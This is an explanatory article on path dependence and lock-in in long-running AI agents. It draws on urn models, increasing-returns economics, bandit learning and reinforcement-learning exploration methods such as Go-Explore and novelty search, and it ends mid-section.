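# How early choices lock in the later course of long-running AI agents

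## What does it mean for an agent's early choices to lock in?

A large language model is a program that reads text and produces more text. By itself, it retains nothing between uses. An AI agent is a language model that other software runs in a loop. In each cycle, the model reads an account of its situation, chooses an action such as searching the web or editing a file, and sees the result. Many agents finish within minutes. Some run for days or weeks, and a few have no assigned task and choose what to work on.

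The model retains nothing between steps, so a long-running agent relies on a written record of its past, which it rereads before each step. An early choice enters this record and can therefore influence much later ones. The early choice has locked in when that influence lasts even though the agent could still do something else.

The idea that early choices lock in comes from the social sciences, where path dependence means that the outcome of a process depends on what happened along the way, especially early on. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of writing on AI and existential risk, distinguishes path dependence, which explains how past events shape later ones, from lock-in, which covers the processes that make an established choice hard to reverse. In societies, established choices often persist less because of their merits than because of sunk costs, organisational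 routines and small accidents.

Take an invented agent. Its operator gives it no task and tells it to do what it likes. On its first day it happens to write a short essay about ant colonies. By day thirty nearly everything it reads, stores and plans concerns ants. (Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, describes a real agent that took up ant colonies for ten cycles. The thirty-day agent is fiction.)

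### The agent loop

The ant agent's first day goes like this:

1. The software assembles the context, meaning all the text the model can read at the moment it decides. The context holds standing instructions, the agent's recent messages and the results of its recent actions.
2. The model decides. Its output is a request to save an essay on how ants find food.
3. The software carries out the request.
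4. The result returns to the context as an observation. This might be a confirmation, an error message or a page of search results on pheromone trails.
5. The agent writes to its stored memory, the notes, records and files that outlast the current context. The note might read: "Finished foraging essay. Next: how colonies choose a nest."
6. Retrieval selects some of those stored memories and puts them into the context for the next decision, and the loop starts over.

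Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of agent memory, write the decision as a draw from a probability distribution:

aₜ ~ π(aₜ | I, oₜ, mₜ)

The action aₜ depends on the fixed instructions I, the latest observation oₜ and the memories mₜ retrieved from the whole store M. An agent may therefore hold notes on forty subjects but choose its next action after retrieving only five notes about ants.

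The other half of the loop is the writing. Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, gives it as

Mₜ₊₁ = U(Mₜ, xₜ, aₜ, oₜ, rₜ)

where U updates the store using the latest input xₜ, the action, its result oₜ and any reward signal rₜ. Put the two equations together and today's action becomes part of the store that feeds tomorrow's. Du warns that a single bad write can pollute the store for many steps. Nothing in the equations requires the write to be bad, though. The ant essay may be a perfectly good essay.

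### Where an early choice comes back in

An early choice affects later work most directly through the model's context. Within a single session, the essay stays in the context, so the model's next output continues a text that is already about ants. Contexts have a size limit, so the software often condenses older history into summaries, and Du notes that each round of compression silently drops details that occur rarely. If the ant agent spent an hour of day two on tide tables, that work could well be gone by the third summary, while the ants remain because they appear on every page.

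Stored memory carries the choice from one session to the next. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) built an agent of roughly this kind in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*. A buffer holds every message of the current session and then resets, while a separate file keeps whatever the agent has chosen to write down. The agent consults that file before proposing its next task. Szeider linked cycles even more directly, by telling the model in its prompt that its final response in each cycle is a private note to itself in the next. An agent that ends day one by planning a second ant essay will start day two by reading that plan. Retrieval that favours notes resembling the current topic would make the agent even more likely to stay on it.

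Files and tools work differently, because they change how much effort each task takes. Suppose that on day eight the ant agent writes a small simulator of foraging ants. After that, another ant experiment takes a few minutes, while an experiment on anything else has to be built from scratch. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page from a research group at Northeastern University, describes real agents that installed their own email software, wrote a start-up script to stop a fault from recurring, and documented the setup so that later sessions could use it.

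Those agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program for persistent assistants that feeds an agent's written self-description back to it. According to OpenClaw's *Agent runtime* documentation, the software inserts a set of files into the prompt on the first turn of each new session. They include operating instructions, a persona file, the agent's name and, if one exists, a long-term memory file. The agent can edit all of these. So if an accident on day one leads the ant agent to add "I study social insects" to its persona file on day six, every later session begins with that description of who it is, alongside the operator's own instructions.

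Li (2026), in *AutoPersonas*, calls this pull "context gravity". The paper is a company preprint about simulated characters and does not disclose how its remedy works, but it clearly describes the feedback loop. The old state shapes the context, the context shapes new material, and the new material then counts as evidence for the old state. Li also points out that the repetition need not show in the wording. The ant agent could write thirty essays that are all about ants without repeating a sentence.

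### Three conditions

Lock-in, then, is the state in which an early choice that could have gone otherwise keeps deciding later ones, although alternatives remain open. That makes three conditions, and any of them can fail while the others hold:

- The early choice could have gone otherwise.
- It changes later choices.
- The effect persists though alternatives remain available.

To check the opening condition for the ant agent, we would start a hundred copies from the same state. If some write about glaciers and others about chess, the agent's choice of ants was an accident. Social scientists have long argued over how large a role chance must play in path dependence. *Measures of Tipping Points, Robustness, and Path Dependence* (2008) reviews the competing definitions, including one that requires early events that nothing before them explains.

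*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) collected 60,000 attempts by coding agents at a standard set of software repairs. Attempts at the same repair often diverged within the first few percent of their text and went on to use different solution strategies. Scores varied from run to run even at temperature 0, which should in theory remove chance from the model's choice of words, because the underlying software and hardware introduce small differences. These results show that identical agents diverge early, but not that the early divergence causes the later differences, since two runs that split at the twentieth word might have split later anyway.

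To show that the early choice changes later ones, an experimenter has to compare runs. They would fork (copy) the ant agent's run at the end of day one, then replace the ant essay with a glacier essay in one copy. If both copies are focused on ants by day thirty, swapping the essay made no difference.

It can be hard to tell whether an agent's early choice caused its later ones or whether they all had the same cause. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write ten-file software projects in which the first file required a choice of cloud provider. Four later files had unrelated purposes and left the provider open. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Google in the first file, Google's average share of those later files was 90.3%. But the model chose Google in 75.6% of first files, so a standing preference could explain both numbers. The results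 for Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus are stronger evidence of lock-in. It chose Alibaba in only 4.5% of first files, yet in those runs Alibaba's average share of the later files was 77.8%. However, Catal and colleagues did not assign the first choice at random, and their measure leaves out runs that began with another provider. Something else, perhaps the wording of a particular task, may have led Qwen to choose Alibaba in both the first file and the later ones.

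Lock-in requires that alternatives stay open, so it doesn't include cases where an agent is simply constrained. If the operator cuts the ant agent's library down to books on insects, that restriction is enough to explain why the agent keeps writing about insects.

*Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) comes close to showing all three conditions at once. In each of thirty independent runs, an agent had to choose one of two peers to hand work to, fifty times. The agents could have switched at any point, but they committed to one peer within the first few rounds and stayed, in some runs with the better peer and in others with the worse. The setting is simplified and no agent chose a goal, but it is a fairly clean case of the same starting point leading to opposite and lasting results.

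### Default, drift and specialisation

If all hundred copies of the ant agent write about ants, the topic is a default, meaning that the model tends to choose it in every run, whatever happened early on. The day-one essay is a result of that default, and if the operator deletes it, the agent will write another. Defaults can even appear because the agent has no memory of what it did. The agent that Nachkov and colleagues built sometimes failed to record that it had done a task, so it proposed the same task again.

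Default and history can also combine in a single run. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) tested models on repeated choices between two options with uncertain rewards. By default, the models almost always picked the option labelled X on the first trial. X sometimes gave a reward, and that history of early wins then reinforced the habit of choosing it.

Drift is gradual movement away from an original goal or character. *Technical Report* (2025), an evaluation of goal drift in language model agents, uses the term for deviation over time from the goal in the agent's instructions. The ant agent never had such a goal, so it can't drift in this sense. If it had been told to catalogue a city's birds and was writing about ants by week four, it would have drifted, whether or not anything on day one caused the change. Lock-in means being unable to get away from the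 starting point, though an agent can also drift into a subject and then get stuck there. Agents can also pick up drift from another agent's record. In a simulated trading task, *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) found that agents which held to their goal under direct pressure often abandoned it when they received the history of a weaker agent that had already strayed.

Specialisation is the hardest of these to separate from lock-in, because a specialist also narrows its focus, often after a lucky start. Bau Lab reports that a new agent is generic and that within a week it has its own email account, browser and social media presence, which most people would call settling in. Specialisation differs from lock-in in what would make the agent change course. If the ant agent's notes have made its thirtieth essay far better than its first, and it moves to wasps as soon as they offer a more interesting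 problem, it is a specialist. If it stays with ants when another subject would plainly serve it better, even after allowing for the effort of switching, it has locked in. The boundary is blurry in practice, since the skill and the simulator are products of the early choice and do make ant work easier.

### One word for two phenomena

Researchers use "lock-in" for both defaults and path dependence. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (Lim, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents assigned to train other language models. On every benchmark and base model, Anthropic's Claude Code mostly began by adjusting all of a model's parameters, while OpenAI's Codex CLI mostly began by adjusting a small part of them. Agents rarely changed strategy afterwards. The paper calls this lock-in, but it is largely a default, because the first strategy depended on which agent was used rather than on chance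 events in the run. *Well Begun, Half Done* (2025) uses "beginning lock-in effect" for path dependence within one chain of reasoning. Its experiments fixed the opening of an answer and had the model continue it eight times, and the model struggled to escape a flawed opening. *Fork-and-Flush* (Cai, Ziakas and colleagues, 2026) also describes path dependence, but uses the term "idea basins" instead of "lock-in". Eight identical runs of a research agent on one task settled on different ideas, and their best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0.

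The distinction matters because the same remedy probably doesn't work for both. When Cai and colleagues cleared their agents' chat history but kept the files, the average score over 11 tasks, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, rose from 0.45 to 0.55. This is consistent with the accumulated history causing part of the problem. Lim and colleagues instead gave their agent a better history, a journal of past results. Its execution improved, but its strategy didn't change. Runs in which the agent was told once, partway through, to switch strategies scored up to 17.44 points higher than runs it continued on its own.

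If one copy in a hundred chooses to write its diary about ants, the operator can restart the agent without its notes and expect a different subject. If all hundred choose ants, the restarted agent will choose them again, and the operator will have to suggest another subject or use a different model. Some agents may need both treatments. Lim and colleagues also had a person review the plan before training began, which changed the strategy the agent settled on but did not stop it from settling. Their agent had a default choice and also tended to stay with whatever it had picked.

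Few experiments have directly tested agents that choose their own goals. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run, which is much shorter than a thirty-day run. Nachkov and colleagues report qualitative observations of one small model, and attribute its repeated tasks to gaps in its memory file and habits from training. Neither study replaced an agent's first choice to see how its later course changed. Much of the evidence for lock-in in self-directed agents is therefore indirect, and comes from agents with assigned tasks, games of repeated choice, and mathematical models of how small leads grow, such as urn models.

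## How can a small early lead grow until one option crowds out the rest?

A small early lead can grow through self-reinforcement, or "rich-get-richer", where choosing an option makes it more likely to be chosen again. A lead can also last through ignorance, when a learner drops an option after a poor start and never finds out that it was the better one. Mathematicians, economists and organisational researchers had studied both processes for decades before language-model agents existed.

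### The Pólya urn

The simplest model of self-reinforcement is the Pólya urn. An urn holds one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back along with another of the same colour, and repeats the process. The ant agent would work the same way if its store began with one note about ants and one about glaciers, and each morning it picked a note at random and wrote another on the same subject.

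The share of red balls settles over time because one extra ball changes it a lot in an urn of three but hardly at all in an urn of three thousand. However, each urn settles at a different share. *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* (Pemantle, 2007) gives the classic result that if an urn starts with one ball of each colour, its final share of red is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An urn is as likely to end up under 10% red as between 45% and 55% red. A hundred copies of the ant agent would each end up with a different mixture of ants and glaciers, even though they all followed the same rule from the same start.

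Early draws have the most influence on the final mix. If the first ball is red, red has a 75% chance of holding the majority in the long run. If the urn already holds 500 balls of each colour, drawing a red one raises that chance from 50% to only about 51%.

Even so, neither colour crowds out the other. The chance that the first n draws are all red is 1/(n + 1), which is 10% for nine draws, 1% for ninety-nine, and approaches zero as n grows. Similarly, an agent that writes about ants 60% of the time and glaciers the rest has hardly shut out either topic, though Pemantle notes that economists have called the urn's random outcome "lock-in".

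With a slight change to the rule, the final shares are no longer random. In Friedman's urn, each draw also adds some balls of the other colour. Even if a draw adds 1,000 balls of its own colour and one of the other, the shares eventually return to half and half, but this can take a very long time. At the growth rate Pemantle gives, halving the remaining imbalance would take more than 10^150 times as many draws as have already been made. If each draw adds ten balls of its own colour and one of the other, it would take about 45 times as many. An agent that makes a few hundred choices would mostly still show the effect of its first few.

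### When the leader gains more than its share

In the Pólya urn, an option's chance of being next equals its share so far. A more general rule raises each count to a power g. If the agent has written a notes on ants and b on glaciers, then

P(ants next) = a^g / (a^g + b^g)

Suppose an agent has 20 notes on ants and 10 on glaciers, so 67% of its notes are on ants. The outcome depends on whether the chance that its next note is about ants is below, equal to or above 67%.

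| g | Chance that the next note is on ants | Long-run result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 59% | Shares even out |
| 1 | 67% | Shares settle at a random value (the Pólya urn) |
| 2 | 80% | One subject takes every note after some point |
| 3 | 89% | One subject takes every note after some point |

*Balls-in-bins with feedback and Brownian Motion* describes the same three regimes, with products in place of subjects and customers in place of notes. When g is below 1, the leading product gets less than its current share of new choices, so its share falls. When g is above 1, it gets more than its current share, so its share grows and it gains even more from the choices that follow.

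Pemantle sets out an argument by Herman Rubin that one option eventually takes every draw, not just nearly all of them. In the argument, each subject has an alarm clock, and each ring represents the agent choosing that subject. When a subject's count is k, the wait until its next ring is random, with an average of 1/k^g. The order in which the two clocks ring follows the choice rule exactly. With g = 2, the average waits are 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, which add up to only about 1.64, so each clock would ring infinitely often within a finite time. When the first clock has done so, the other has rung only a finite number of times, and every draw after its last ring goes to the first clock's subject. With g = 1, the average waits are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Their sum grows without limit, so neither clock rings infinitely often in a finite time, and both subjects keep being chosen. *Strongly reinforced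 Pólya urns with graph-based competition* (2014) gives the condition for any weighting rule: one option takes all but finitely many draws if the sum of 1/weight over all counts is finite.

Exclusion can also start very early. Take g = 2 and counts of 1 and 1, so that the first draw is a coin toss. Say it goes to ants, which makes the counts 2 and 1. Ants then have a 4/5 chance of taking the next draw, a 9/10 chance of taking the one after that, then 16/17, and so on. The chance that the agent never writes about glaciers again is the product of k²/(k² + 1) for k from 2 upward:

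4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 × 25/26 × … ≈ 0.54

When g = 2, every later choice repeats the random first choice in more than half of all runs. That share is about 22% when g = 1.5 and about 82% when g = 3. It also depends on how much history there is before the first draw. With g = 2, drawing ants first raises the chance of ants on the next draw from 50% to 80% when the counts start at 1 and 1, but only to 50.5% when they start at 100 and 100.

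An option that has led for a while usually keeps its lead. Oliveira (2018), in *The Onset of Dominance in Balls-in-Bins Processes with Feedback*, proved that when g is above 1 and the counts are already large, an option with more than half of them will very probably keep about that share or more. Being the better option gives only limited protection against being crowded out. Suppose glaciers are the better subject and have twice the weight of ants at the same count. With g = 2, the agent still writes only about ants, from its first draw onward, in about 10% of runs.

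Ordinary rules can have an effect similar to squaring an agent's counts. In one urn model that Pemantle discusses, someone looks at three randomly chosen balls and adds one of the majority colour. The share of one colour then always goes to zero. An agent that read three random notes and wrote about whichever subject came up most would behave in the same way. If two thirds of its notes were about ants, it would write about ants 74% of the time.

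### Arthur's competing technologies

In an urn model, the tendency to repeat is part of the rule. The economist W. Brian Arthur gave a reason for it in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). He modelled a market in which each technology improves as more people adopt it, which economists call increasing returns.

Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order. Half the buyers naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer adds up the appeal of a technology and the benefit from its earlier adopters, then picks whichever total is higher. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, a restatement of the model, gives the payoffs for someone who prefers A as

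- payoff from A = a + r × (number who already have A)
- payoff from B = b + r × (number who already have B)

where a is larger than b, and r is the benefit that each earlier adopter adds. Buyers who prefer B have similar payoffs with the preference reversed.

Suppose each buyer values their favourite of two technologies, A and B, 3.5 units more than the other, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds 1 unit to its value. At first all buyers follow their own taste, so A's lead over B rises and falls like a running tally of coin tosses. Once A is four buyers ahead, even people who prefer B do better with A, so everyone buys A after that. From an even start, it takes 16 buyers on average for one technology to get four ahead, and each is equally likely to do it. If A gets two ahead, its chance of winning the market rises to 75%.

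Arthur pointed out that the result is unpredictable and inflexible. An observer who knows every buyer's tastes and payoffs can predict that one technology will take the market, but not which one, because that depends on who happens to arrive early. The result also gets harder to reverse over time. Just after A takes over, a subsidy of one unit would win back the buyers who prefer B, but a hundred sales later it would have to be more than a hundred units. Economists dispute how often real markets have settled on a worse technology in this way, but the mechanism works whether the winner is better or worse.

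The ant agent's successive days are a bit like Arthur's buyers. On some days a glacier might appeal to it slightly more than an ant colony, but its foraging simulator and notes make ants the easier subject, and each ant project adds to them. The comparison has a limit, because a simulator can save only so much time. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983), which sets out an earlier version of the model, points out that two technologies can share the market if the benefits of further adoption run out. Likewise, if the appeal of glaciers sometimes outweighs the most time the simulator can save, the agent will go on writing about both.

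### Habit without any benefit

Arthur's technologies improve with use. *By Force of Habit* (Moran, Fosset and colleagues, 2020) instead models a choice between equally good options that don't improve with use. An option becomes more appealing only because the agent has chosen it before, as when someone goes to the same place for lunch every day out of habit.

The perceived value of option x at time t is

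U(x, t) = U₀ × (1 + sum of φ(t − t′) over all past times t′ when the agent chose x)

Here U₀ is the option's true value, and φ says how much a past choice still counts after a given time. At each step the agent considers one randomly selected alternative y and switches to it with probability

1 / (1 + exp(β × [U(x, t) − U(y, t)]))

where β measures how closely the agent follows differences in perceived value. If β is zero, it switches half the time regardless. If β is very large, it almost never moves to something that looks worse.

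Whether an agent gets stuck on one option for good depends on how quickly its memory fades. If memory fades fast enough that the total pull of habit has a ceiling, the agent always leaves its current option eventually. The average stay is roughly exp(β × h) steps, where h is that ceiling and U₀ is set to 1. This is about 150 steps when β × h is 5 and about 22,000 when it is 10. Someone who watched an agent with a β × h of 10 for a thousand steps would probably conclude, wrongly, that it was permanently stuck.

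If memory fades more slowly than 1/t, habit can grow stronger without limit, and there is a real chance that the agent never leaves its choice, even though that choice is no better than the alternatives. If memory fades exactly as 1/t, the agent keeps exploring when β is below a critical value and can get trapped permanently when β is above it. At the critical value, the agent has an even chance of keeping its current choice for as many more steps as it has already run, whether that is 1,000 or 10,000.

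Moran and colleagues also found that agents get trapped more easily when they can move only to neighbouring options, because they keep coming back to the same ones. That might matter for an agent that picks each subject by association with the last, since it can move from ants to bees in one step but probably not from ants to tax law.

All this assumes that the agent comes to prefer what it has already done. If φ is negative, the agent tires of what it has done and generally explores all the options.

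### Stuck for lack of information

Even an agent with no tendency to repeat past choices can also get stuck by choosing whatever has worked best so far. Researchers study this with multi-armed bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses between options with unknown rewards. A greedy learner always picks the option with the best average result to date.

Let one option succeed 60% of the time and the other 50%, and let the learner try each of them once. The chance that the better option fails and the worse one succeeds is

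0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20

The better option now has an average of 0 and the worse one an average of 1. The worse option's average can't fall to 0 however often it fails, because it includes a success. The learner therefore never tries the better option again, and that option's average stays at 0. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) describes this as a classic example of how greedy choice fails.

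The total risk is higher than 20%. Both options fail their first trial in another 20% of runs. If the learner then picks at random until something succeeds, the worse option succeeds first in about 45% of those runs, and the learner stays with it forever. That adds 9 percentage points, not counting the runs in which both options succeed on their first trial.

Slivkins and colleagues worked out when this happens in general. A greedy learner can get permanently stuck on a worse option if its results from that option would look the same in some possible world where the option was the best. In the example, a 50% success rate from one option is consistent with the other being useless. If the learner knew in advance that the two rates added up to 110%, it could infer from the 50% rate that the other option was better, and it would switch. An agent that has written thirty decent essays about ants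 has learned almost nothing about how well essays about glaciers would have gone.

A little more exploration may not solve the problem. In *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026) cite earlier proofs that greedy learners can fail even after many initial samples of each option. They study a series of users who each make several choices and can see everyone's past results. Each user is willing to experiment, but only for their own benefit, and the group can still permanently abandon the better option. An agent that explores a little in each session, but only as much as improves its results within that session, would face much the same risk.

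Greedy choice can nevertheless do well when there are very many options. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) explains that a greedy learner which discards every option that fails on its first trial ends up trying a lot of them, so it gets some exploration for free. An agent that can write about anything may therefore lose little by dropping one good subject, though it will narrow all the same. (Language models can also learn to be greedy: in *When Greedy Wins* (2025), training on bandit problems made them more likely to abandon the best option for good.)

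### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, described the same asymmetry in people and organisations and called it the hot stove effect. The name comes from a Mark Twain story, retold in Fujikawa's *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, about a cat that sits on a hot stove and afterwards avoids cold ones too. Someone who overrates an option keeps using it and discovers the mistake, but someone who underrates it stays away and so doesn't learn that it is better than they thought. Denrell and March found that this biases learners against risky options, which often start with a bad result, and against novel ones, which often go badly until the learner has had some practice.

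A learner can become biased against an option without avoiding it completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives an example in which the true average payoff is 0. A learner samples an option twice, then takes ten more samples if the average so far is positive but only one more if it is negative. On average, a first average of +1 shrinks to about 0.17 because ten new results dilute it, while a first average of −1 shrinks only to −0.67. When payoffs have a standard deviation of 1, the mean of the final averages is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners finish with a negative average, even though every learner calculates it correctly. The bias fades as samples accumulate, but if the ant agent had one bad day with glaciers and allows them only one more day a month, the bias could outlast the run.

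Forgetting can help keep an early lead from crowding out other options. Denrell and March found that slower learning, less precise learning and less reliable recall all made learners more willing to try risky and new things, but also made them persist longer with options that really were bad.

### Competency traps

Levitt and March (1988), in *Organizational Learning*, describe a competency trap, in which an organisation gets good results from an inferior procedure, uses it more, and so never gets enough experience with a better procedure to make it worth using. They give the example of software users, who learn which program to use while also getting better at the one they are using.

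Studies of aircraft production found that the labour needed for the nth airframe was roughly the labour for the first multiplied by n^(−a), for some constant a. If the ant agent follows the same rule with a = 0.3, and its first ant essay takes 60 minutes, its tenth takes 30. A first glacier essay would take 50 minutes whenever the agent wrote it, so by then an agent that looks only at the next essay stays with ants. But the sixth glacier essay would take less than 30 minutes, and the tenth would take 25.

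According to Levitt and March, an organisation is more likely to fall into the trap if it quickly learns which procedure to prefer, because it settles before it has practised the alternatives. The trap is less likely if the organisation gets better at a new procedure quickly, since the awkward phase is then short. It is also unlikely to hold if the new procedure is much better. If the first glacier essay had taken 20 minutes, the agent would have switched straight away.

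### Where an agent departs from the models

Most of these models start with a fixed list of options. Under the power rule, a subject with a count of zero has no weight, so the agent could never take it up. Real agents constantly come across new subjects in search results or in their own earlier work. Their subjects also overlap. An essay on the architecture of ants' nests could be another essay about ants or the start of an interest in architecture, and a researcher counting subjects has to decide which.

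An agent forgets, whereas the urn never loses a ball and Arthur's buyers never give up what they bought. In the model by Moran and colleagues, forgetting frees the agent from old habits by weakening them according to their age. But the summaries Du describes lose rare details first, which could increase the lead instead.

The models also leave out the outside shocks an agent meets, such as broken tools, surprising web pages and messages from its operator. Occasional shocks may change the outcome less than one would expect. Under the power rule with g = 2, if a coin toss picks between ants and glaciers one day in ten, neither subject can disappear, but the leader still ends up with about 95% of the essays. The shares would even out only if the coin decided more than half of all days. A message from the operator could have a much larger effect than a coin toss, because the agent may write it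 down and reread it every day afterwards.

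## What did reinforcement learning discover about agents that stop exploring?

In a bandit problem, an agent can try any option with a single choice, but in many other problems it must first get a long series of actions right. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to maximize reward, have studied agents in this position for decades. They found that an agent can stop exploring even when its designers reward it for finding new things.

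### Rewards for novelty

A reinforcement-learning agent observes its environment, acts, and receives a reward, such as points in a game. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training gradually adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine how it chooses actions.

If rewards are rare, the agent has little to learn from. In the Atari video game Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to make hundreds of precise moves between rewards. Designers therefore often add an intrinsic reward, which depends on the agent's own experience rather than on the task. The main approach is to use a weighted sum of the task reward and the intrinsic reward, according to *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022).

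A common intrinsic reward is a novelty bonus that shrinks with each visit. Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, use a version in which an observation earns

bonus = 1 / √(N + 1)

where N is the number of times the agent has already made that observation. The first sighting earns 1, the fourth earns 0.5 and the hundredth earns 0.1.

### Detachment and derailment

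A bonus like this gets used up. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019), in *Go-Explore*, showed how that could strand an agent, using a hypothetical example with two mazes:

1. The agent starts each attempt between a west maze and an east maze.
2. By chance it goes west. The bonus leads it a little further in each time, until it has explored about half of the west maze and used up most of the bonus there.
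3. A random action then takes it east, where every place still earns the full bonus. It explores the whole east maze.
4. The eastern bonus runs out. Half of the west maze is still unexplored, but the path to it now earns almost nothing, and the agent has forgotten the way.

The agent first learned the western route one step at a time because each new step earned a bonus. Now it would have to find the whole route by luck. If the route passes 20 junctions with two exits each, an agent that picks exits at random will follow it about once in a million attempts.

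Ecoffet and colleagues call this detachment. The agent loses a promising area it has found but no longer has a reason to revisit. Forgetting is essential to detachment. Neural networks tend to lose old skills when they train on new ones, so an agent that spends weeks in the east maze can forget the route through the west. A large enough store of past experience could in theory prevent this, but large stores make training less stable.

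Derailment is a different problem. The agent does have a reason to go back, but its own exploration stops it from getting there. Many agents explore by occasionally taking a random action. If a route needs 100 correct actions and the agent acts at random 5% of the time, it gets through without a random action in only 0.6% of attempts. Cutting the rate to 1% raises that to 37%, but then the agent hardly explores when it arrives.

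*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) provides direct evidence for derailment from a simulated robot arm trained to pick up an object and put it on a shelf. With a novelty bonus, the arm discovered how to grip the object in all 20 runs. But in 18 of them it couldn't do so reliably, gripping the object at most a tenth as often as it touched it, even though gripping often earned one of the highest bonuses available. The evidence for detachment is weaker because it comes mainly from the success of an algorithm that addresses both problems at once.

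### Go-Explore

That algorithm, Go-Explore, keeps an archive of the different situations it has reached. It groups similar situations into cells so that the archive stays a manageable size. In the 2019 version for Atari games, two screens belonged to the same cell if they looked identical after the program had shrunk them to 11 by 8 grey pixels. Go-Explore then repeats four steps:

1. Select a cell from the archive, favouring promising ones such as those it has rarely visited.
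2. Return to that cell without exploring on the way. In a simulator, the program can simply reload a saved state.
3. Explore from there. In the Atari experiments this meant taking 100 random actions.
4. Add any new cells to the archive, along with the route to each. If the program has found a better route to a known cell, it replaces the old one.

In the two-maze example, the halfway point of the west maze would stay in the archive while the agent explored the east. The 2019 version gives every cell some chance of being selected, so the agent would eventually return to that point. After exploration, a separate phase trains a neural network to follow the best routes reliably despite random disturbances in the game.

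Ecoffet and colleagues tested the full method on eleven Atari games that were hard for earlier programs to explore or that those programs had played worse than people. In 2021 it beat the average human score in all eleven games and the best earlier program in ten. It tied with the best earlier program in Freeway, where both reached the maximum score.

| Game | Go-Explore | Best earlier program | Average human |
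|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 43,791 | 11,618 | 4,753 |
| Pitfall | 6,954 | 0 | 6,463 |
| Private Eye | 95,756 | 26,364 | 69,571 |
| Freeway | 34 | 34 | 30 |

When the cells also recorded facts about the game, such as the player's room and keys, the average score on Montezuma's Revenge rose to 1,731,645, above the human world record of 1.2 million.

Reloading a saved state is a big advantage that few real environments offer, but a version that had to travel back to each cell by itself still averaged 97,728 on Montezuma's Revenge, using the same extra facts. At about the same time, a program called Agent57 beat human scores on every Atari game in the standard set without such an archive, though under easier test conditions.

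An agent that seeks novelty can still lock itself into a narrow set of options, because the order in which it discovers them matters. If the agent had finished the west maze before it went east, it would have lost nothing. Keeping a record of abandoned options and a way to return to them prevents this kind of lock-in.

In 2026 Viteri and colleagues proved that a novelty bonus can lead to worse exploration even if the agent maximises it perfectly. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may or may not ring one day, and at startup the agent makes a permanent choice between two modes. One reveals whether the alarm will ever ring but leaves the display off, while the other shows random digits and colours on the display but reveals nothing about the alarm. Over any period of 64 steps or more, every policy that earns the largest possible novelty bonus chooses the display. This is an extreme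 version of the noisy-TV problem, in which meaningless randomness keeps an agent's attention because it always looks new.

The result isn't an example of lock-in, because the machine is artificial and its choice is permanent. An archive would not help, because the agent cannot return to the startup screen. Viteri and colleagues also found that some rewards based on what the agent learns about its world prevent the mistake, at least when the number of possible worlds is finite.

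### Archives of different solutions

Two of Go-Explore's creators had earlier developed novelty search, a more radical method that ignores the goal. It evolves a population of neural networks and selects those that behave most unusually to reproduce. A network's novelty is the average distance between its behaviour and the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive of past ones.

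The best-known test used simulated robots in a maze whose dead ends came close to the exit. Evolution that favoured robots finishing nearer the exit solved the maze in 3 of 40 runs, slightly worse than random selection, which solved it in 4. Novelty search, which favoured robots that finished in places few others had, solved it in 39. Robots that finish in a dead end near the exit score well on closeness, and those that begin to find a way out score worse at first. Under novelty search, a dead end stops scoring well once a few robots have finished there.

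The method did much worse after the experimenters removed two of the maze's outer walls, because a robot could always score well by stopping at a new spot in the empty space outside. It succeeded in 5 of 100 runs, against 2 of 100 for selection by closeness. An agent that can write about anything also has many easy ways to do something new. If the ant agent's operator told it to do something new every day, it could comply for years by covering one species of ant at a time.

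MAP-Elites, another method from evolutionary computation, guards against this by sorting solutions into a grid based on a few features the designer picks in advance. According to *MAP-Elites with Descriptor-Conditioned Gradients and Archive Distillation into a Single Policy* (2023), the program fills some cells with random solutions, then repeatedly picks stored solutions at random, alters them and tests the results. A new solution goes into the cell that matches its features if that cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

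For the ant agent, one side of the grid might be the field of study and the other the type of work, such as an essay, a simulation or a data set. A brilliant essay on ants could replace another biology essay, but not a simulation of a glacier, even a mediocre one. The agent could still start new work from the glacier simulation, however long it had spent on ants.

*Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) introduced the method. It described its performance data as preliminary, but noted that the map the method produces can supply a replacement when a behaviour stops working. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026) applies the same idea to agents that learn a series of tasks. It tests 1,000 candidate policies and aims to keep 256 varied ones, so that the agent has more than one policy to build on later.

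### What to do after going back

Go-Explore combined several ideas, so you can't tell from its scores how much each one contributed. *First Go, then Post-Explore* (Yang, Moerland and colleagues, 2022) isolated one of them. Its agents repeatedly picked a place they had seen before, favouring rarely visited ones, and tried to get there. Some then took a fixed number of random actions from that place (post-exploration), while the others stopped when they arrived.

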